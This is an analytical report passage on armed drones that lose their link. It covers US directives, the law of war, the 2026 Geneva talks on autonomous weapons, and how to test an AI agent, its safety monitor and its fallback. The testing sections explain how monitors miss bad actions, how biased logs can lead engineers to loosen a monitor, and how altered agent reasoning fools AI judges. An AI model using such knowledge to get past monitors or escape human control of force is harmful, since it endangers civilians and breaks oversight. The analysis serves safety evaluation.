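The three officials conduct the special review before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they must verify, among other things, that the design keeps engagements within the intended time and area and accounts for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they also need evidence from tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action. They do not have to verify that a human can call the weapon back. The directive's general standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the officials could decide that a careful choice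 of time and place before launch meets it.

### What the categories miss

Engineers could test the behaviour described in the 2012 clause by cutting the link during a trial, but the 2023 category depends on what a weapon is intended to do. If an operator marks one of two adjacent trucks and then loses the link, the tracker might jump to the other truck. The drone may then be about to kill the wrong people, but it is still semi-autonomous because nobody intended the switch.

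The directive classifies such an attack as an unintended engagement, and developers must reduce that risk to an acceptable level. According to the glossary, this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The Pentagon therefore does not expect a weapon to abort at the slightest doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt is too much. The Pentagon's 2021 safety guide includes wording close to the deleted clause, but as guidance for designers.

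The categories also don't account for how long ago the operator chose the target. A drone sent after a particular convoy still counts as semi-autonomous 96 minutes later, however much the situation has changed. Only the limits on time and area address this problem, and only if the commander sets them tightly.

The supervised interceptor may be the most awkward case. It is exempt from the special review partly because it is designed so that operators can stop it. In 2012, this exemption covered only weapons on board crewed platforms and the static defence of staffed installations. In 2023, the Pentagon extended it to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and to networked defence, in which the weapon may be far from the base it protects. Supervising these weapons is more likely to depend on a link that an enemy can jam. The category depends on the design, so an interceptor would presumably still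 count as "operator-supervised" when nobody could reach it. The Pentagon may accept this gap because this is the case in which aborting can cause the most deaths.

One provision of the 2023 text comes close to requiring an onboard safeguard. It requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Once the link is lost, only something on board can disengage or deactivate the system. An onboard monitor could do this, but a manufacturer could probably argue that a timer is enough.

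The deputy secretary of defense can waive the special review when the military need is urgent. The 2012 text did not allow the deputy secretary to waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits that restriction, but another paragraph still requires legal reviews for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Congress has also legislated on waivers. According to the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the section amends the previous year's act to include provisions for legal reviews.

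### The overdue update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. News and web searches on 5 December 2026 found no updated text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may not have published the update, so the 2023 version is the latest available for comparison.

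The update has to be consistent with the memorandum's policy, which supports conflicting approaches to link loss. AI systems must be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor what they do and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody on the ground can do this for a drone without a link, so a strict reading would favour an onboard monitor or at least an automatic time limit. But under the same paragraph, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. If a drone always aborts when it loses its link, an adversary can prevent its use by jamming it. The paragraph refers to contractual clauses and seems aimed mainly at suppliers, but opponents of a strict abort rule could still cite it.

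Outside experts have focused on the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This could matter for link loss because the software may run on the ground. If it selects a truck and a hurried operator approves without looking closely, the drone that flies off counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though no human has really examined its target.

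The Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for uncrewed forces is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

### A targeting doctrine that relies on human monitoring

In April 2026, the Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carries the report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

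A new doctrine chapter on the future of targeting forecasts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems", but it does not authorize any weapon to attack. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

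If a human initiates the attack by choosing a vehicle, that choice still matters after the link is lost, but if the AI initiates the attack and the human's role is to watch and object, losing the link removes the human's entire contribution. A system designed to operate under human monitoring would then be fully autonomous for as long as the jamming lasted, whether or not anyone had approved it for that. The Pentagon could avoid this by requiring such systems to stop initiating attacks when the link fails, which is roughly what the 2012 clause, since deleted, required of semi-autonomous weapons. Bloomberg's report mentions no such requirement in the doctrine.

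### What the law of war demands before launch

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to a drone whether or not it has a link. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises three duties:

- distinction: parties must distinguish between civilians and combatants;
- proportionality: they must avoid disproportionate civilian harm;
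- precautions: they must take feasible steps to protect civilians.

None of these duties requires continuous control of a weapon. Artillery can be used lawfully even though a shell can't be recalled once it is fired. But an attacker who gives up the ability to cancel an attack for longer than a shell's flight has to know more at launch.

The rule of distinction requires the commander to have good reason to believe that whatever the drone attacks will be a lawful target at the moment of impact. This belief is much easier to justify for a tank that an operator marked 25 seconds earlier than for a lorry that a drone will find by itself an hour later.

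For proportionality, the commander has to compare the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage, and without a link the comparison must hold for the whole period in which the drone might attack. Suppose that a market next to a fuel depot opens at noon. Before noon, an attack would kill no civilians, and afterwards it would kill eight. If a drone without a link is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 11:50 and 12:10, the expected number of deaths is:

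(50% × 0) + (50% × 8) = 4

Lawyers do not reduce proportionality to a sum like this, but the sum shows the value of the link. An operator with a working link could call off an attack after noon. A timer that disarms the warhead at noon would prevent the same deaths, because the commander knew when the market would open. A timer could not replace the operator if the market had no fixed hours.

Precautions include the choice of weapon. A commander may be able to attack a target 10 km away with either a fibre-optic drone, which stays connected to its operator, or a drone that flies the last stretch without a link. The choice may not matter if the target is in an empty field, but if it is next to a village, the commander would struggle to justify using the drone that nobody can stop when the connected one was available and likely to work. An aircraft under radio silence can often still receive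 signals, so keeping a receiver on board for a recall order may be a feasible precaution.

### The duty to call off an attack

Link loss most directly affects a rule in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under this rule, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined.

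Suppose a commander launches a drone against a depot and loses the link. Ten minutes later, a scout reports that families have taken shelter there. It is now apparent that the attack may be unlawful, but the commander cannot stop it, and it would be odd to blame them for that. The legal question is whether it was reasonable, at the time of launch, to send a weapon that nobody could recall to a place where families might take shelter.

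The case is harder if only the drone has the information. Its camera may show the families clearly while everyone on the ground believes the depot is empty. The law places its duties on people, so it is debatable whether anything can "become apparent" when no person has seen it. The better reading is probably that an onboard check, if feasible, is one of the precautions the attacker must take before launch. A default-to-abort rule would then carry out a decision humans had made in advance to suspend the attack. The alternative reading, that nobody has broken the rule because nobody knew, would give armies a perverse incentive to build weapons with cameras but no onboard check.

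Such a rule can fulfill only part of the duty, because a missed time limit or a low confidence score can trigger it, but a surrender or the arrival of wounded people can't do so reliably. Anews reports that the UN human rights office doubts machines can make the complex assessments the law requires.

### What states agreed in Geneva in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also sets rules for self-destructing mines. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on what its chair calls elements of an instrument in a United Nations transcript. The group did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

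The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The word "can" suggests that the description covers a drone that searches for targets only after losing its link, even while the link still works. A drone that can only follow a human's choice of target seems to fall outside the description.

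The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report is not binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

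Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has reason to stress what was deleted from the text. Even so, these deletions matter more for a weapon without a link than for most others. Some unpredictability may be tolerable while an operator can intervene, but once nobody can, the commander depends on having predicted the weapon's behaviour correctly. Monitors, interlocks and abort rules are also design features, which a text about only the use of weapons covers less fully.

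The dispute then moved to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, New Zealand and four other countries had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (about 55%). This was not enough to start negotiations because the parties decide by consensus.

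They settled on a weaker mandate, which gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The agreement creates no new restrictions on weapons.

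### How much control, and when

The Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. These restrictions include effective human supervision and the limits on targets, duration, area and number of strikes discussed earlier. The limits can work without a link, but it is hard to see how supervision could. If supervising a weapon means being able to stop it, the Red Cross position would probably rule out long flights without a link. It might still permit an attack in which the signal fails a few seconds before impact, especially if a human chose the target.

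Some states reject a requirement for live control. In a statement recorded in a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment in the expert group's final report should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, or as creating any standard beyond existing law. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States also sought flexibility on how humans exercise judgment. That fits Directive 3000.09, which allows them to exercise it before launch.

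Türkiye's objection is reasonable because a rule requiring constant control would forbid many existing guided missiles and let an enemy make a weapon unlawful by jamming it. But rejecting constant control does not settle how long a weapon may act alone, or in what surroundings. Without numerical limits on time and area, a state could claim that its weapons are under human control whether they fly unwatched for 25 seconds or for 96 minutes.

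Ukraine says a human must make any decision to strike, Reuters reported. A drone can meet that standard without a link if it keeps following a vehicle its pilot chose. If it loses contact and then picks its own target, it can meet the standard only if the decision to launch counts as the decision to strike.

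## How can these safeguards be tested, and what record survives?

An agent, a monitor and a fallback can each pass their own tests and still fail when control passes from one to another. Testers therefore have to cover four things:

- the agent: how often it picks a wrong target or leaves its permitted area;
- the monitor: how often it misses a bad action, and how often it blocks a good one;
- the handover: whether the fallback takes over in time, and whether the agent stays out of the way afterwards;
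- the whole aircraft with its link jammed, its position spoofed or its sensors damaged, including several of these at once.

Testing safeguards together matters because jamming can trigger several at once. For example, a missed heartbeat signal may trigger the aircraft's return home at the same time as the loss of satellite navigation triggers a landing.

### Faults between the parts

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested a search-and-rescue drone system that their research group had developed over eight years. Its mission software runs on top of a separate autopilot, and a pilot can take over with a handheld controller. The team ran 11,160 simulated flights in which they changed the flight mode at varying moments, sometimes adding wind, compass interference or noise in the satellite signal. Seventy-seven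 flights ended in failure, which the team traced to eight real faults and three false alarms caused by errors in their checking rules.

One fault depended on timing. If the pilot tried to take control within the first second of take-off, the drone ignored the command every time. Between one and five seconds it ignored 65% of commands, and after five seconds it ignored none. The command worked only once the autopilot had handed over to the mission software, so a separate test of either program could easily have missed the fault. In another case, the drone kept switching between landing and flying towards an outdated position. When the team repeated this with a real drone, it nearly crashed and the pilot had to save it, which a pilot could not do without a link.

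The developers had found only one of the eight faults in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. This was one system with a small engineering team, so the study doesn't show how many such faults a military drone would have. It does suggest that ordinary test flights rarely include the conditions that trigger them.

Some faults occur only when more than two conditions combine. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a drone that reached the edge of its permitted area, where nobody had set an action. It switched to a mode that responds to the throttle. The pilot had accidentally left the throttle slightly too high, and the drone climbed rapidly and flew north.

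Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three settings each for the link, the navigation, the camera and the stage of flight make 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen flights can include every pair of settings at least once. But Richard and colleagues caution that this shortcut assumes that faults involve only a few factors, which nobody has validated for AI agents. The drone runaway in *HIFuzz* required a combination of three factors.

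### How many clean trials are enough?

If a drone fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, then:

chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A drone that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. This is what engineers mean when they say that 300 clean trials support a failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean trials needed is 3 divided by the failure rate. Even one failure raises it considerably:

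| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

If each trial destroyed a $5,000 drone, 3,000 trials would cost $15 million. If engineers fix a fault partway through the trials, strictly speaking they have to start counting again, because they are now testing different software.

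The totals can also hide how few trials some conditions received. If testers divide 300 failure-free trials equally among six conditions, each condition gets 50, which is only enough to support a failure rate below about 6% for a single condition such as spoofing.

The monitor gets even less testing, because only the agent's mistakes test whether it can catch them. If 5% of the agent's proposed attacks are wrong, 300 sorties give the monitor only 15 wrong attacks to block. Even if it blocks all 15, testers can conclude only that it probably misses fewer than 18% of wrong attacks. Getting 300 natural errors would take 6,000 sorties. It is much cheaper to replace the agent with a program that proposes wrong attacks on purpose. However, these deliberate errors may be easier to catch than the agent's own, especially those caused by a sensor that the agent and monitor share.

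### Why simulated trials may not count in full

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests, but they are useful only if the simulator behaves like the real world. Chambers and colleagues tried six of their simulated faults on real drones, and four recurred. The other two involved geofences, the software boundaries that keep a drone inside an area. In the simulator, the drone ignored or delayed a pilot's command after crossing the boundary, but the real drone obeyed. The real geofence also often triggered earlier than expected. These differences are a concern for testing engagement limits in a simulator. The team did not flight-test the fault most relevant to jamming, which was caused by satellite-signal noise, because they could not easily control the signal outdoors.

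Simulated trials are also rarely independent. Suppose that testers run 100 flights on each of 30 maps, and that flights on the same map tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.1. A standard approximation gives:

effective number of trials = 3,000 ÷ [1 + (99 × 0.1)] = about 275

So 3,000 clean runs would support a failure rate of about 1%, not 0.1%. More runs would not reveal an error common to every map, such as a simulated camera that never shows glare.

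An adaptive enemy causes a different problem, because the formula assumes that test conditions resemble those in use. A recognition model might fail on one test scene in 1,000 because of an unusual paint pattern. If the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every vehicle, the model could fail nearly every time, even though the test result was correct. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. They can find such patterns before the enemy does. But if they find none, that result can't be turned into a confidence percentage, because the enemy may be more inventive or have longer to look.

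### What published tests cover

None of the public sources cited here reports testing an armed agent, its monitor and its fallback together under jamming. The closest tests cover separate parts of the problem, and most are small.

Several papers concern flight without satellite navigation. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a drone that corrects its estimated position using a stored map of ground heights. On three flights of 343 to 622 metres, the correction reduced typical position errors from 8, 36 and 31 metres to 5, 13 and 10 metres. In some tests, the team gave the drone a wrong starting position to see whether it could recover, which is a good way to test for a bad map match.

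*Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) reports simulated missions with satellite navigation switched off. In one, the aircraft failed to detect the ground and did not complete its landing. In a later one, it flew about 2.4 km and ended 21.6 metres from its destination, within the 25 metres allowed. A further 145 software tests passed, but the paper rightly doesn't count them as missions. The missions had different aims, so their results can't be combined into a failure rate.

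*GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) describes 20 field trials of jamming a small drone's control link. The jammer disconnected the drone in 19 of them, at distances of up to 50 metres, and the other was a flight with the jammer switched off. The trials measured how well the jammer worked, and many took place with the drone on the ground, so they provide little evidence of what an autonomous drone does after losing its link.

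A language-model agent has also flown real drones with a safety layer between it and the controls. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports that 25 of 27 scored trials passed, all on one day in August 2026. The drones flew inside a netted cage, below 3 metres and no faster than 2 metres per second. A safety pilot could override them by radio throughout, so the trials did not test link loss. The paper calls the trials demonstrations and does not calculate a failure rate.

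That restraint is sensible with so few flights. In *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025), a drone completed 12 of 15 flights in the hardest forest. That is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%.

When a safety pilot takes over during a test, nobody learns whether an automatic fallback would have worked. This limits tests like those on the VISTA and the Learjet, which *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes.

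### Narrower claims for AI agents

Since testers cannot yet support broad claims about how language-model agents behave in the field, Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower ones. Several would suit a drone without a link:

- The agent has a defined role and operating conditions, and testers sample from those conditions. Self-driving car developers already work this way.
- Testers judge every step and not just the result. A drone that hits the right truck after crossing a forbidden area has failed.
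- Testers repeat identical runs to learn how much the agent's behaviour normally varies, so that they can recognise a real change.
- Testers reassess the whole system when any part of it changes.

For the last point, they cite an experiment in which two AI models each complied with less than 3% of a malicious user's requests, but the user obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining the models. The experiment tested a deliberate attack on software, not an agent and its monitor, but it shows that a system can be unsafe even when each part tests as safe.

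The paper by Richard and colleagues is more useful as a list of what to test than as evidence that the tests would work. They drew their 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts found through personal contacts. They ran no experiments, and many of the methods they suggest come from preprints that nobody has validated in military use. They also leave human supervision largely unassessed.

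### Which records survive an attack?

Unlike a company reviewing a networked agent, an army whose munitions destroy their own logs has to obtain the record in some other way:

| Source | What it shows about a wrong attack | What it shows about a wrongly aborted attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected recorder | The agent's last inputs and the monitor's decision, if someone finds it | The same | It adds weight and may lie in enemy territory |
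| Delayed upload | Nothing after the last successful transmission | Nearly everything, if contact resumes | The jamming may last until impact |
| Video sent before link loss | Whether the operator chose the wrong target | Whether the target looked valid at that point | It misses whatever changed later |
| Recovered aircraft | Little, except from drones that failed to explode | Full logs | Recovered drones are not a typical sample |

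Delayed upload works better if the drone sends a summary first. The time, position, target label, confidence score and monitor decision might fit in 100 bytes. Twenty-five seconds of video at 2 megabits per second takes 6.25 million bytes. A brief gap in the jamming could be long enough for the summary but not for the video.

A good log also includes the raw sensor data and the software version, so that engineers can replay the decision. The replay shows how that version responds to those inputs, but not how the drone would behave in general. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for this data. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rate of AI judges by up to 90%.

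An army that encrypts its logs keeps them from the enemy, but also from outside investigators like those who read the data on the unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia.

### How missing records mislead

Suppose 1,000 drones attack, of which 900 hit the right target and 100 hit a wrong one. Reconnaissance crews look mainly where they expect the target to be, so they confirm 70% of the correct attacks but only 20% of the wrong ones.

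recorded correct attacks: 900 × 70% = 630

recorded wrong attacks: 100 × 20% = 20

The records show that 3.1% of attacks were wrong, but the true figure is 10%. If an army doesn't know which attacks go unrecorded, its records prove very little. If it observed 100 out of 1,000 attacks and two of those were wrong, the true share of wrong attacks could be anywhere from 0.2% to 90.2%.

Logs from recovered aircraft are also a biased sample. The monitor in an earlier example blocked 95 correct attacks and 45 wrong ones, and let five wrong ones through. If the drones that abort come home and the others explode, engineers will have logs of all 95 false alarms and none of the five misses. The monitor will seem too cautious to them, and they may loosen it.

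When the lens was smeared in that example, the monitor blocked only about 23 wrong attacks. The recovered logs would contain fewer such blocks than before, so the agent would appear to have improved.

Missing logs also delay repairs. If an update makes 2% of attacks wrong and an army carries out 100 attacks a day, there are two wrong attacks daily. Engineers might need three recorded cases to recognise a pattern:

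| Share of wrong attacks that leave a usable record | Average time to three records | Wrong attacks by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 days | 3 |
| 20% | 7.5 days | 15 |
| 5% | 30 days | 60 |

An army could reduce the bias by randomly choosing one attack in 20 before launch, then either sending a second aircraft to film it or fitting a protected recorder. Crews must not pick the easy missions, and analysts must count a chosen attack that leaves no record as unknown, not a success. Random selection does not find faults much faster, but it gives a fair estimate of how common they are.

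### Testing while the software keeps changing

At 20 test flights a day, 300 trials take 15 days and 3,000 take 150. If developers update the software every week, they will replace the tested version before even the shorter test ends. Waiting also leaves a faulty monitor in use while testers examine its replacement.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testing to keep pace with the AI model's development and to continue after the system enters service. Testers also need a separate set of test data that includes unfamiliar examples and possible erroneous inputs. They must never share it with the developers, who could otherwise tune the model to the test. Testers must also consider whether compressing a model to fit a particular platform changes its performance, which matters for the small computers on cheap drones. But the manual does not yet apply to generative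 AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so it would not cover a drone with a language-model agent.

Recent US plans put more weight on results in the field. According to MeriTalk, an outlet that covers government technology, the Pentagon's Project Agincourt will connect robotics companies directly with military units. An October 2026 letter from two of its officials says that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". Combat tests a drone against an enemy who adapts, which no test range fully reproduces. But combat performance is weak evidence about wrong attacks unless someone records them, and a manufacturer whose drones keep good logs may look worse than one whose drones keep none.

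A reasonable compromise would be to let developers update the agent quickly but require independent testing before any change to the monitor is released. Quick agent updates are acceptable because the proofs for simple monitors still hold when the agent changes. An urgent change that only makes the monitor stricter could be released sooner, except on interceptors, where an unnecessary abort can lead to deaths.

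Even an update to the agent alone needs a combined test, since it could introduce a fault in the handover. Flying the nine paired scenarios five times each would take just over two days. Those 45 flights would probably expose a fault that appears every time two of the tested conditions coincide. If none of them failed, though, that could rule out only failure rates above about 6%.
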